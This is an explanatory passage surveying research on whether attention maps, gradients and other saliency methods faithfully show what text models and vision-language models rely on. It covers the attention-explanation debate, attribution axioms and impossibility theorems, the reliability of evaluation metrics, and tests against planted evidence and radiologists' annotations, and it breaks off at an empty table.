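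Kobayashi and colleagues measured the length of the transformed value vectors, which attention weights leave out, in BERT, a transformer that encodes text. The lengths typically varied by about 22 per cent around a head's average. Rarer words had longer vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75), but rarity had almost no correlation with attention weight (0.06). Separator tokens received large weights but contributed little because their vectors were short. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) gives a more extreme illustration, where a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 contributes twice as much as a weight of 1 on a vector of length 1.

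Accounting for length is still an incomplete correction, because a long vector has no effect on "yes" if it is perpendicular to $g$, and two long vectors can cancel each other out.

### Mixing between positions

The three-patch example also assumes that each vector describes only its own patch, which stops being true after the first attention layer. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) used gradients to estimate how much each input word contributed to BERT's internal vectors. A word's share of the vector at its own position fell with every layer, though it usually remained the largest share. Most of the added information came from nearby words.

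In a VLM, the visual encoder mixes information across patches before the language model receives them. A patch of lung next to the heart may therefore carry information about the heart's edge, and high attention to that patch would look like a mistake on the map. The language model can mix the information further. The word "cardiomegaly" in the question may collect information from the image, and the position that produces "yes" may then attend to that word. A map of that position's attention to the patches would miss this route.

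Information can also bypass an attention layer through the residual connection. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, compared the vector that arrives from other positions with the vector a position keeps from itself:

$$r = \frac{\lVert \text{from other positions} \rVert}{\lVert \text{from other positions} \rVert + \lVert \text{from the same position} \rVert}$$

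In BERT-base, this ratio is 97 per cent when calculated from attention weights alone and 49 per cent with attention rollout, which gives the residual connection half the total weight. It fell to 19 per cent when Kobayashi and colleagues included the sizes of the vectors and the normalisation step that follows. They left out the feed-forward networks, which also transform the vectors in each layer.

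Positions can mix heavily over the whole model even when the ratio is low at each layer. If we treat the ratio as a share of information, which is a rough approximation, a position keeps 81 per cent of its content at each layer, but only about 8 per cent after BERT-base's 12 layers. A low ratio also means that most of what a position holds at a given layer was already there before that layer. If a head in layer 5 of a deeper model moves information about the heart to the answer's position, the residual connection can carry it to the output, and an attention map from layer 20 may not show the heart at all.

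### The debate over text models

Researchers first tested these concerns on text classifiers from before transformers were widely used. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) mostly covers models in which a recurrent network reads the text in both directions and an attention layer then takes a weighted average of its internal vectors. Jain and Wallace argued that if attention explains a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and very different weights should give a different prediction.

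Jain and Wallace found that a recurrent network's attention weights agreed weakly with gradients and with the effect of deleting each word. The rank correlation with gradients, where 1 means identical rankings, averaged between 0.08 and 0.47, depending on the dataset and class. The correlation with the effect of deleting each word averaged between 0.05 and 0.44. When they replaced the recurrent network with a simple encoder that processes each word separately, the correlations with gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84.

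Next they kept the rest of the model fixed and shuffled the attention weights 100 times for each text. For one negative film review, the median change in the predicted probability was only 0.006. They also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing a classifier's output by at most 0.01. In the same review, the original weights emphasised "waste", while the alternative weights emphasised "was" and led to the same prediction. Such alternatives were common, but much harder to find for records that the model classified as showing diabetes, probably because a few words in those records are decisive.

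The formula for contributions helps explain the shuffling result. If every word had a value effect of 1, any set of weights would give a score of 1. A recurrent network can come close to this by spreading the evidence over many positions. The prediction then depends little on the weights, even though it may depend heavily on the word "waste" in the input.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set attention weights to zero and rescaled the rest, as in the last column of the table. Removing the item with the highest weight usually changed the output more than removing a random item, but in most cases it did not change the predicted class. They then removed items in order until the class changed. Ordering by attention often required fewer removals than random order. But in every model with an encoder, ordering by the gradient with respect to the weights required fewer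 removals than ordering by attention at least 1.6 times as often as it required more.

In the X-ray example, this gradient is the value effect, and multiplying it by the weight gives the contribution. Serrano and Smith also tried that product, and it often needed slightly fewer removals than the gradient alone. Their results therefore agree with the formula. In models with no encoder to mix the words, attention did about as well as the gradient or better, which suggests that mixing is part of the problem.

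Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlations but objected to their alternative attention weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters learned jointly with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace chose the alternative weights separately for each text, which gave them great freedom, and never showed that any one model would produce them all.

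Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained whole models to imitate the original predictions while attending differently. On film reviews, one such model matched the original's accuracy, and its outputs differed from the original's by 0.014 on average. Its attention differed by 0.41 on a scale with a maximum of 0.69. Models can therefore attend differently and still make nearly the same predictions, but the differences in attention were smaller than those found by searching separately for each text.

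They also tested whether the models needed attention at all. On one set of news articles, a model forced to weight all words equally scored 0.960 on F1, a measure of classification accuracy, compared with 0.964 for learned attention. Shuffling the weights in such a model is weak evidence about attention in models that need it. The gap was wider on diabetes records, at 0.706 versus 0.775.

In another test, they gave the weights to a simpler network that saw each word without its context. On the diabetes records, this network scored 0.753 with the original attention weights, 0.404 with equal weights and 0.503 with weights from a model trained to attend differently. Learned attention is therefore not arbitrary. The test shows that the weights pick out words that are useful for the task, but not that the original model relied on those words.

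Wiegreffe and Pinter's last objection concerned the word "explanation". If an explanation only has to be plausible, the existence of another one does not refute it, but they agree that alternative weights should concern researchers if it has to be faithful. The confusion extends beyond attention. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) found that papers use the same term for different properties of explanations and different terms for the same property. A claim about grounding requires faithfulness, so defending attention as merely plausible does not support using a map to show that an answer is grounded.

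The most durable results of the debate are the weak correlations Jain and Wallace found between attention weights and importance measured by gradients or word deletion, and Serrano and Smith's experiments with removing attention weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter found the correlations convincing, and the removal experiments did not require invented sets of weights. Neither result necessarily holds for VLMs, which have many attention layers and generate text instead of choosing from a few classes. Jain and Wallace also acknowledged that neither gradients nor word deletion is a ground truth.

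Brunner and colleagues asked whether transformers also allow alternative attention weights. A head's output has only as many dimensions as its value vectors, so a long sequence has more weights than the output can determine. For $n$ tokens and value vectors of $d_v$ dimensions, the weights can vary in at least $n - d_v - 1$ independent directions without changing the output, even though they must stay positive and add to one. With 256 patches and 128 dimensions, there are at least 127 such directions. In the X-ray example, weights of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 would also give a score of 0.70.

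*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) qualifies this result. A head cannot produce every set of weights, because it computes them from queries and keys of limited size. The size of the keys also strongly affects whether the weights are unique. This resembles Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection that alternative weights must come from a model that could produce them.

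The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) considered the debate unlikely to end soon. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) proposed leaving the debate behind, and questioned why anyone who wants a faithful score for each input token would prefer attention to methods designed for that purpose. The answer depends on whether those methods give better guarantees.

### Gradients and axioms

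A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, which can differ from the effect of a larger one. Let $h$ be the amount of evidence for an enlarged heart, and let the model's score be $f(h) = \min(h, 1)$. At $h = 2$, the function is saturated, so slightly more or less evidence leaves the score at 1 and the gradient is zero. Removing all the evidence lowers the score to 0, so a feature can have a zero gradient even when the score depends on it completely.

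A gradient can also be large when changing the variable barely changes the output. The function $0.01\sin(1000h)$ has a gradient of 10 at $h = 0$, but its value always stays within 0.01 of zero.

Axioms are properties that a method must have for every model, and some of them rule out such failures. Sarpong and Commey use them to compare methods. Their sensitivity axiom requires a non-zero score for any feature that changes the prediction, and the plain gradient violates it when $h = 2$. Integrated gradients, starting from a reference of $h = 0$, give the correct total in the same case:

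$$(2-0)\int_0^1 f'(2\alpha)\,d\alpha = 2 \times 0.5 = 1$$

They satisfy completeness, which means their scores add up to the change in output from the reference to the input. If a VLM gives "yes" nearly the same score for an X-ray and for an all-black reference image, the scores over all pixels must add up to almost zero. A user who sees this total will know that replacing the whole image with black would barely change the score for "yes", but the usual rescaled heatmap hides the total. Attention weights always add up to one, so their total doesn't provide this information.

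An explanation method is implementation invariant if it produces the same map for any two models that compute the same function. A measure of grounding needs this property if a model's reliance on an input means how its outputs change when that input is altered, because two such models respond identically. Input gradients and integrated gradients are implementation invariant, but attention maps are not. Wiegreffe and Pinter came close to showing this in practice by training models to imitate another model's predictions with different attention weights, although the imitators matched the original only approximately and on a limited set of texts.

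Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions, but an input's attribution doesn't show how much the output would change if that input were hidden. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ equal 1 when the left and right edges of the heart are visible and 0 when they are hidden. The output is $\min(x_1 + x_2, 1)$ for the earlier model, which can judge heart size from either edge, and $x_1x_2$ for a model that needs both. With both edges visible and a reference of zero, integrated gradients assign 0.5 to each edge in both models. Hiding the left edge leaves the first model's output at 1 but lowers the second's to 0.

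### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this loss of information can be severe. Their theorems cover methods that satisfy completeness and linearity:

$$\sum_j \phi_j(f) = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}\,f(X), \qquad f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j) \;\Rightarrow\; \phi_j(f) = \phi_j(f_j)$$

Here $\phi_j$ is the score of feature $j$, and $\mu$ is the reference, which can be a single image or a distribution of images. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. Integrated gradients and SHAP both satisfy the two conditions. SHAP averages the effect of adding a feature over all possible orderings of the features.

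The theorems concern a user who wants to know how the output would respond to changes in a feature near its current value. For example, the user may ask whether the model responds to a watermark on an X-ray. The user sees only the attribution score and has to choose between "responds" and "does not respond". Let sensitivity be the probability of detecting a response in the worst case over all models that respond, and specificity the probability of correctly reporting none in the worst case over all models that do not. For every rule the user could apply to the score,

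$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 for both, so no rule guarantees better results than guessing.

This conclusion assumes that some of the reference lies outside the range of changes the user asks about, as a black image usually does. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere, which neural networks of moderate size can do.

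An example with a single pixel shows why the theorem holds. The pixel has a brightness of 1, the reference is 0, and three models all output 1 at the current brightness and 0.5 at the reference. Near a brightness of 1, the first model's output rises as the pixel gets brighter, the second's falls and the third's stays flat. Completeness gives the pixel a score of $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$ in all three models, so the score does not show how the output would change if the pixel were slightly brighter.

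Linearity extends the argument to models that take many inputs but depend on only one. One can give any local behaviour any attribution score by choosing the model's output at the reference. An input can therefore have a high score even if small changes to it do not affect the output, or a score of zero even if they affect it strongly.

Since this is a worst-case result, real models might be easier to interpret. Bilodeau and colleagues partly address this by studying functions of the form $ax^n - x$, drawing $a$ from a normal distribution. Under mild conditions on the reference, the sign of any complete and linear attribution at $x = 1$ differs from the sign of the true slope at least a quarter of the time.

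They also trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all the tests. Simpler methods, including plain gradients, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. The image networks were small, and the tests altered one pixel at a time, whereas people read heatmaps by region. But the theorem extends to groups of features, so reading by region does not avoid the worst case.

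The theorem is narrower than Sarpong and Commey's summary of it, which is that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. Integrated gradients satisfy both axioms, but their scores are not a reliable basis for inferring local behaviour. The theorem does not apply to attention maps, because they are not complete, but this does not guarantee that they are reliable. Plain gradients do have a guarantee, but only for sufficiently small changes.

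The theorems leave room for methods that query the model about a specific task. To find out whether the output responds to a pixel, one can change the pixel and run the model again. Suppose that the output changes by at most $L$ per unit of change in the pixel, and that the user wants to detect a response of size $\varepsilon$ within a range $\delta$. Bilodeau and colleagues show that $n$ random queries achieve perfect specificity and

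$$\text{sensitivity} = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L = 1$, a response of 0.01 and a range of 0.05, five queries give a sensitivity of 92 per cent. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels that vary together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that ten pixels require about 20,000 queries for a sensitivity above 90 per cent.

A patch of 14 by 14 pixels contains 196 pixels, which is too many to try every combination, so anyone testing a region can try only a few replacements. RISE and other methods that hide parts of the image do this with a practical amount of computation, but Bilodeau and colleagues note that nobody has yet established mathematically when such methods are reliable.

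## Agreement between methods, and tests with a known right answer

Theory guarantees little about the maps people use, so the case for them has to rest on experiments. The easiest experiments look for convergent evidence by checking whether different methods give similar maps for the same answer, or whether different ways of scoring maps favour the same method. In more demanding experiments, the experimenter already knows what the model relies on and checks whether a map shows it.

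### How consistent the scores are

Researchers usually compare saliency methods using a faithfulness metric, which scores a map by altering the input and recording how the output changes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) used three coefficients from psychological testing to see whether such metrics give consistent results. They treated the network as a person taking tests, each saliency method as a test, each image as a rater who gives all the tests, and the metric's scores as the marks.

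Inter-rater reliability is the extent to which a metric ranks the methods in the same order on every image. Tomsett and colleagues measured it with Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the images' rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement that chance would produce. A value of 1 means that every image gives the same ranking, and 0 means that the rankings are random.

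Inter-method reliability is the correlation, across images, between the scores that one metric gives to two methods. It is high when both methods explain the same images badly. Internal consistency is the correlation between two metrics' scores for the same maps, which indicates whether the metrics measure the same thing.

Tomsett and colleagues trained a small network to sort 32-by-32-pixel photographs into ten classes, and made maps for 10,000 test images with four saliency methods. They added an edge detector, which ignores the network, as a baseline. One metric overwrote the highest-scoring pixels first, which should cause a large drop in the output if the map is faithful. Another started with the lowest-scoring pixels, where the drop should be small. A third overwrote single pixels and correlated each drop with the pixel's score.

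The highest alpha was 0.48, well below the 0.65 that researchers often treat as a minimum. Including the edge detector raised alpha, because the metric consistently ranked it low. Without it, the highest alpha was 0.37 and the lowest was 0.04. A method's average score over a dataset therefore poorly predicted whether it would give the best map for the next image.

Low alphas do not prove the metrics are wrong. One method may be more faithful on some images and another on others, in which case even a perfect metric would rank the methods differently from image to image.

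The correlations between metrics are a more serious problem. Depending on the saliency method, scores from overwriting single pixels had correlations of 0.00 to 0.34 with scores from overwriting the highest-scoring pixels first. Scores from the highest-first and lowest-first metrics had correlations of 0.11 to 0.77. A faithful map should cause a large drop on the highest-first metric and a small drop on the lowest-first metric, so if the two agreed, their scores would be negatively correlated. The positive values suggest that both metrics partly measured how easily any alteration disrupts an image's classification. This could also explain some of the inter-method reliability, which averaged between 0.13 and 0.67 without the edge detector.

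The edge detector also got one of the best scores when the lowest-scoring pixels were painted over first. It beat methods designed to explain the network, even though its output contains no information about the network. Tomsett and colleagues explain that it gives low scores to large blocks of uniform colour, and that painting over these blocks removes little of the information the network uses.

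These coefficients measure only consistency. A valid metric must be reliable, but a reliable metric can still measure the wrong thing. Tomsett and colleagues say that testing validity would require the correct maps, which are exactly what saliency methods try to estimate. They tried to create correct maps by generating images from rules, but this worked only with very simple models, whose results did not resemble those from more complex ones. Because they tested only one network, they present their findings as an illustration that metrics can be unreliable.

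Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, obtained better reliability with a different kind of metric. They arranged four photographs in a square, two from a target class such as tabby cats and two from other classes. If the model can tell the classes apart, a map for "tabby" should place its positive scores on the cats. Precision is the share of the positive scores that does so:

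$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{positive scores on the target photographs}}{\text{all positive scores}}$$

Precision had an alpha of 0.71 for ResNet50, a 50-layer classifier, on 10,000 such mosaics covering the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet photo dataset. Alpha rose to 0.88 for mosaics of cats and sports cars, but for VGG11, an 11-layer classifier, it stayed below 0.6 on every dataset. Reliability therefore depended on the model and the images as well as the metric.

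The improvement has a drawback, because precision measures only whether a map highlights the right photograph. Fresz and colleagues note that a map with a single coloured pixel on a cat would score perfectly. It could do so even if the pixel was on the cat's tail and the model relied on its ears. Messick called this kind of problem construct underrepresentation.

### Agreement through a shared bias

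Two maps can agree because both are right or because both have the same fault. Fresz and colleagues tested methods on mosaics of two breeds of mountain dog that laypeople find hard to tell apart. Across these mosaics, the precision scores of some methods, including Grad-CAM and SHAP, had correlations close to 1, although the methods performed badly. On more varied mosaics, the correlations stayed below 0.8. The researchers conclude that some of the methods "fail jointly".

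The mountain dog example also shows why it is hard to diagnose the cause when methods fail together. If the classifier relied on fur that both breeds share, a faithful map would highlight all four photographs and score poorly on precision. If it relied on a small difference between the breeds, the same map would be unfaithful. The methods would agree closely in both cases.

Methods that work in similar ways, such as two gradient methods that both emphasise edges, are especially likely to share faults, much like the peer ratings in Campbell and Fiske's data. Agreement between an attention map and an occlusion map is better evidence, because few faults would affect both in the same way.

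### Disagreement about different questions

Two maps can also disagree without either being wrong. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, argue that much of the disagreement between popular methods comes from how they define a feature's effect. They trained a network on data from a formula that includes the terms

$$Y = X_1 + X_2 + X_3^2 + \cdots$$

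where $X_1$ averages 0, $X_2$ averages 2 and $X_3$ averages 0.5. Suppose that a model has learned the formula exactly and receives the values $X_1 = 1$, $X_2 = 2$ and $X_3 = 1$. The three methods below then give these scores:

| Method | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 1 | 2 | $X_3$ |
| Integrated gradients, reference of zero | 1 | 2 | 1 | $X_2$ |
| Integrated gradients, reference of average values | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | $X_1$ |

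Each method ranks a different feature highest, and all the scores are correct. The gradient measures the effect of a small change in each feature. A reference of zero measures the effect of each feature having its current value instead of zero. With average values as the reference, $X_2$ scores 0 because it is already at its average.

For an X-ray, a saliency map computed against a black reference shows what distinguishes the image from a blank one, while a map computed against an average X-ray shows what distinguishes the patient from a typical patient. If the maps disagree, that is evidence against one of them only after someone has specified which change to the image matters. Attention maps are harder to defend in this way, because an attention weight does not measure the effect of any particular change.

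The metrics that might settle such disputes also give conflicting results. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* reports this for classifiers of tabular data. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, give a text example in which four methods explain why a classifier judged a one-line film review to be positive. LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the input, ranks first and word deletion ranks last on a metric that counts how many top-ranked words must be removed before the classifier changes its decision. Those two positions are swapped on another metric, which checks whether the top-ranked words alone are enough to preserve the prediction.

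Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy (2026), in *Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy*, found a similar conflict in three VLMs with 2 to 7 billion parameters. They ranked eight saliency methods and a random baseline twice, once by altering the image and once by altering the text. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.06, or practically none. On MMStar, a set of questions designed to require the image, it was 0.50. With only nine methods to rank, even that was not statistically significant.

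Ky and colleagues blame redundancy between image and text. If a VLM can answer "Is there a tennis racket?" from the question alone, hiding the racket barely changes its confidence, so the metric gives a low score to a map that highlights the racket. Their example treats a box drawn by a person around the racket as the perfect map. But if the answer does not depend on the image, that map is plausible but unfaithful, and the low score is correct. The score is misleading only when the model uses both inputs and either alone would be enough. A method could also be good at scoring patches and bad at scoring words, in which case we should not expect the two rankings to match.

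Their proposed replacement measures synergy, the extra effect that highlighted patches and words have together. In simplified form,

$$s = f(\text{both}) - f(\text{patches only}) - f(\text{words only}) + f(\text{neither})$$

where $f$ is the model's confidence in its answer. The full metric averages this quantity as more and more of the highlighted input is added or removed. Attention rollout scored 0.101 on average and AttnLRP, which passes relevance scores backwards through the attention layers, scored 0.102. Two methods designed for VLMs, LLaVA-CAM and TAM, both scored 0.081. Random maps scored 0.073, so even the best method was only modestly better than chance.

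This ranking favours attention-based methods, but the metric does not measure faithfulness in general. Suppose a VLM is fully confident when it has either the relevant patches or the relevant words, and has no confidence when it has neither. A map that finds the evidence in both inputs then gets $1 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -1$. A map that ranks the evidence last stays at 0 for most of the calculation, so the worse map gets the better score. Ky and colleagues validated the metric by showing a correlation of 0.92 with the Shapley interaction index, a measure of synergy that takes more computation because it averages the same kind of difference over many combinations of inputs. This shows that the metric approximates the index well, but not that either measures reliance.

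### Diagnosticity

Chan and colleagues proposed to judge a metric by whether it prefers the more faithful of two maps. They call this diagnosticity and define it for a metric $F$ as

$$D(F) = P(u \succ_F v \mid u \succ v)$$

Here $u \succ v$ means map $u$ is more faithful than map $v$, and $u \succ_F v$ means the metric ranks $u$ as more faithful. Nobody knows for certain which maps are more faithful, so Chan and colleagues paired a map from an established method with a map of random scores. If the established map is more faithful than the random one with probability above $1 - \varepsilon$, the estimate differs from the true diagnosticity by less than $\varepsilon$.

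They tested six metrics on 8,000 pairs for each combination of three text datasets and two classifiers. The best was comprehensiveness, the fall in the predicted probability after removing the top-ranked words. It gave the established map the better score in 77 per cent of pairs for BERT and 76 per cent for a convolutional network. Sufficiency, which keeps only the top-ranked words, did so in 74 and 75 per cent. For a metric based only on whether removing the top word changes the predicted class, the figures were 8 and 10 per cent. These low figures are mostly due to ties, because removing one word rarely changes the class of either member of a pair.

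The best metrics failed about a quarter of the time on what should be an easy comparison, where guessing would fail half the time. Some of the failures may come from the established maps, since Chan and colleagues assume that $\varepsilon$ is small without measuring it. That assumption would be riskier for images, where Bilodeau and colleagues found that SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing at identifying local behaviour.

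The test's design also favours some metrics. One of the established methods scores each word by the effect of deleting it, so a metric based on deletion will score its maps higher than random ones. Someone checking a VLM needs to distinguish a faithful map of an X-ray from an unfaithful one that looks convincing, which is much harder than rejecting random scores. Chan and colleagues suggest that future work use a transparent model, such as a linear regression, to supply correct maps.

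### Planted captions and synthetic scenes

An experimenter can also supply the right answer by controlling what a model learns. In an early example, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues trained image classifiers on photographs with captions written across them (*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, 2018). The captions named the correct class more often in some training sets than in others, so a network could learn to rely on the caption, the picture or both. To find out which it had learned, the researchers tested it on photographs without captions, where a network that had relied on the captions lost accuracy.

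They then showed saliency maps from these networks to 50 people and asked how important the picture and the caption were to the model. People correctly identified the more important of the two 52 per cent of the time, when guessing would have achieved 50 per cent. They were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

The experiment included a check that the networks used the planted captions, so the failure lies with the maps or with how people read them. The figure of 52 per cent does not separate these causes. For example, a map might give the caption a larger share of its total score when the network relied on it, but the difference might be too small for anyone to notice. Either way, the result is damaging for a tool meant to inform users. However, it concerns classifiers that predate current VLMs and is not direct evidence about attention maps.

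Arras, Osman and Samek (2022) built *CLEVR-XAI* from CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes of simple objects with questions about them. Because a program generates each scene and question, the objects that determine the answer are known. CLEVR-XAI marks the pixels of these objects in a mask for each question and scores a saliency map by how well it matches the mask.

Such a mask shows what a model should use, which may not be what it does use. *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a synthetic dataset in which objects at the centre and at the edge of the image both determined the label. The network reached 100 per cent accuracy but ignored the central objects. A faithful map of this network would have omitted half of the planted evidence, and a comparison with the mask would have counted the omission as an error. So even when a model is highly accurate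 on CLEVR, the dataset's masks may not show what that model uses.

### Networks with hand-set weights

Zhang and colleagues removed this uncertainty by setting the network's weights themselves. Their main network identifies which of several colours covers the most pixels in an image. It has one detector for each colour, which combines separate checks of a pixel's red, green and blue values:

$$C(r,g,b) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) - 2\big)$$

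Each check $I$ gives 1 if its value matches exactly and 0 otherwise. Three matches produce an output of $3 - 2 = 1$, and two or fewer produce 0. Later layers count the detected pixels of each colour, so every pixel in a coloured patch matters equally and background pixels do not matter.

Zhang and colleagues scored maps by precision, the share of the map's total score on relevant pixels, and recall, how fully the map covers those pixels. They combined the two into an F1 score and set 0.5 as the pass mark. The outcome depended heavily on each method's settings:

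| Method | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients and occlusion | With the true background colour as the reference | With a black reference |
| LIME | With regions from SAM, a modern segmentation model | With regions from Felzenszwalb's older algorithm |
| DeepSHAP, a fast version of SHAP | When the test ignored the sign of the scores | When positive and negative scores had to match |
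| Grad-CAM | For evidence in favour of a class, against a smoothed mask | Not applicable, since it gives no negative scores |

The result for integrated gradients is the most worrying for X-rays. The true background had a value of 20 out of 255 in each colour, which most people would struggle to tell from black. Background pixels score zero when the reference has that same value, but with a black reference they can receive nonzero scores even though the network ignores them. Zhang and colleagues knew the correct reference because they had designed the network, but nobody knows it for a VLM that reads X-rays.

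The same networks can test the metrics, which Tomsett and colleagues could not do because they had no correct maps. Zhang and colleagues ranked the saliency methods by their agreement with the right answer and compared this ranking with those from three metrics that alter pixels. They did this for two versions of the network, one that ignores unfamiliar colours and one that responds to them unpredictably, as a trained network might respond to an unnatural image. The table gives the rank correlations.

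| Metric | Ignores unfamiliar colours | Responds unpredictably |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion (adds the highest-scoring pixels first) | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion (removes the highest-scoring pixels first) | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N (compares summed scores with the change in output) | 0.81 | 0.65 |

In the second version, insertion was useless for choosing between methods. This supports the worry that an altered image can change the output merely because it looks unusual. Deletion and Sensitivity-N also got worse but remained informative.

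The test leaves no doubt about what the model used, but its results may not carry over to trained models. The main network has 17 layers and about 675,000 parameters, but it contains no attention layers and only counts colours. Zhang and colleagues treat the test as a sanity check. If a method fails, that disproves the claim that it is faithful for every model of this type. A method that passes might still fail on a network that combines its inputs in a more complicated way.

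### Two VLMs that reason differently

*GridVQA-X* (Belsare et al., 2026) applies the idea of planted evidence to explanations that link images and text. Its images are grids of coloured shapes, with questions such as how many red circles are to the left of a blue pentagon. To answer properly, a model has to find the circles and the pentagon and compare their positions.

Belsare and colleagues made two versions of the dataset. In the shortcut version, red circles appear only inside the region that the question asks about, so a model can count all the red circles and ignore the pentagon. The spatial version adds red circles outside that region, which makes the shortcut fail. They then trained one MDETR model on each version. MDETR is a transformer that locates the objects a text describes, and they trained it to answer questions as well.

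They confirmed that the first model had learned the shortcut. Its accuracy fell from 100 per cent on its own dataset to 49 per cent on the spatial one. On questions that named two reference objects, each by colour and shape, it fell to 8 per cent. It stayed at 100 per cent on questions that involved no positions, so the model could still recognise the shapes.

The evidence about the other model is weaker. It was accurate on the spatial dataset, which Belsare and colleagues designed to defeat four families of shortcut, so it probably uses spatial reasoning. But accuracy alone cannot establish what a model uses, because the network in AttributionLab was accurate even though it ignored central objects.

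A faithful method should produce different maps for the two models. Belsare and colleagues tested three methods and measured the share of each map's score that fell on the relevant objects. For MultiViz, a gradient-based method, this share was about 0.44 for both models. Its highlighted areas also barely overlapped the objects, with an intersection over union below 0.05 on the spatial dataset. The figure was about 0.20 for DIME, which is designed to separate the effects of image, text and their combination.

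MultiSHAP, which estimates how patches and words interact, located objects best, with an intersection over union above 0.50. But it highlighted red circles in the wrong region, and it placed more of its score on the relevant objects for the shortcut model (0.689) than for the spatial model (0.616). A user could easily take its map of the shortcut model as evidence of sound reasoning.

Belsare and colleagues regard any score on the extra circles as unfaithful when the spatial model produces the answer. They argue that changing an irrelevant object doesn't affect the correct answer, so only the target circles and the pentagon can be part of the explanation. This holds for removing a red circle from the wrong region, which leaves the count unchanged, but not for turning a green square in the right region into a red circle, which raises the count by one. So the "unique" right answer depends on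 which changes the experimenter allows, as reliance does in general.

Belsare and colleagues also tested two methods that produce a single number for how much a model combines image and text. EMAP attributed about 60 per cent of the shortcut model's predictive power to combining the two, which they call a hallucination. But even the shortcut needs the question to identify which shapes to count and the image to find how many there are, so a fairly high number could be correct. The result for MultiViz is stronger evidence of failure, because its highlighted areas barely overlapped the objects that the spatial model needs to answer.

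GridVQA-X is closer than AttributionLab to how maps are used on VLMs, because its models are trained transformers that take both images and questions. But its grids, unlike a chest X-ray, contain only a few kinds of object with sharp boundaries, and its models do not generate text one token at a time. The methods tested also differ, since Belsare and colleagues tested no attention maps, and Ky and colleagues left out MultiSHAP because its computation grows exponentially with the number of patches and words. MultiSHAP, which located objects best in tests with planted evidence, is therefore impractical for current VLMs. The attention-based methods that did best on those VLMs were scored with a metric that nobody had checked against a known answer.

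## Comparison with human annotations and human gaze

Nobody knows in advance what an ordinary VLM relies on in an ordinary photograph, so researchers often compare its maps with what people look at or mark. In *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering* (2016), Das and colleagues tested whether people and deep networks look at the same regions. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues, 2026) cites it among several studies that found a poor match. In another of these studies, on image captioning, a saliency model that uses only visual properties of the image matched people's attention better than the captioning model's attention did.

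The human data can be gaze recorded by an eye tracker, or boxes and outlines that annotators draw around the evidence. The two can differ for the same person. A radiologist might look over both lungs before answering a question about the heart, but would draw the box around the heart.

### Scores and baselines

Let $M_j$ be a map's score for patch $j$, $R$ the region a person marked, and $B$ the part of the map above some threshold. The pointing game counts a hit if the highest-scoring patch lies in $R$, and reports the percentage of images with a hit. Another score is the share of the map's total that falls inside the region:

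$$\text{share} = \frac{\sum_{j \in R} M_j}{\sum_j M_j}$$

Intersection over union (IoU) and the Dice score both compare $B$ with $R$:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|B \cap R|}{|B \cup R|}, \qquad \text{Dice} = \frac{2|B \cap R|}{|B| + |R|}$$

For a single image, Dice equals $2\,\text{IoU}/(1+\text{IoU})$, so it adds no information to IoU.

All these scores depend on the size of the region. If the box around the heart covers 20 per cent of an X-ray, a random point hits it 20 per cent of the time and a uniform map has a share of 20 per cent. Highlighting the whole image gives an IoU of 0.20 and a Dice score of 0.33. A useful map has to do better than that, and also better than several simple baselines:

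| Baseline | How to make it | What it means if the map does no better |
|---|---|---|
| Centred blob | Highlight the middle of every image | The position of the evidence could explain the score |
| Average map | Average the method's maps for other images | The score may not depend on this image |
| Edge map | Highlight sharp changes in brightness | The score may not depend on the model |
| Shifted box | Score the same map against a box moved elsewhere | The map does not favour the evidence over other places |

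The first two baselines are especially important for X-rays, where the heart is always in nearly the same place.

### Chest X-rays in XBench

XBench compares maps from seven CLIP-style models with regions that radiologists marked, across 12,601 cases and 36 findings from seven datasets. Luo and colleagues made the maps from cross-attention or from the similarity between image patches and the name of a finding. For Dice and IoU, they tried thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and reported the best result. The table shows results for four of the models on the pneumonia dataset, as percentages.

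| Model | Pointing game | Dice | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
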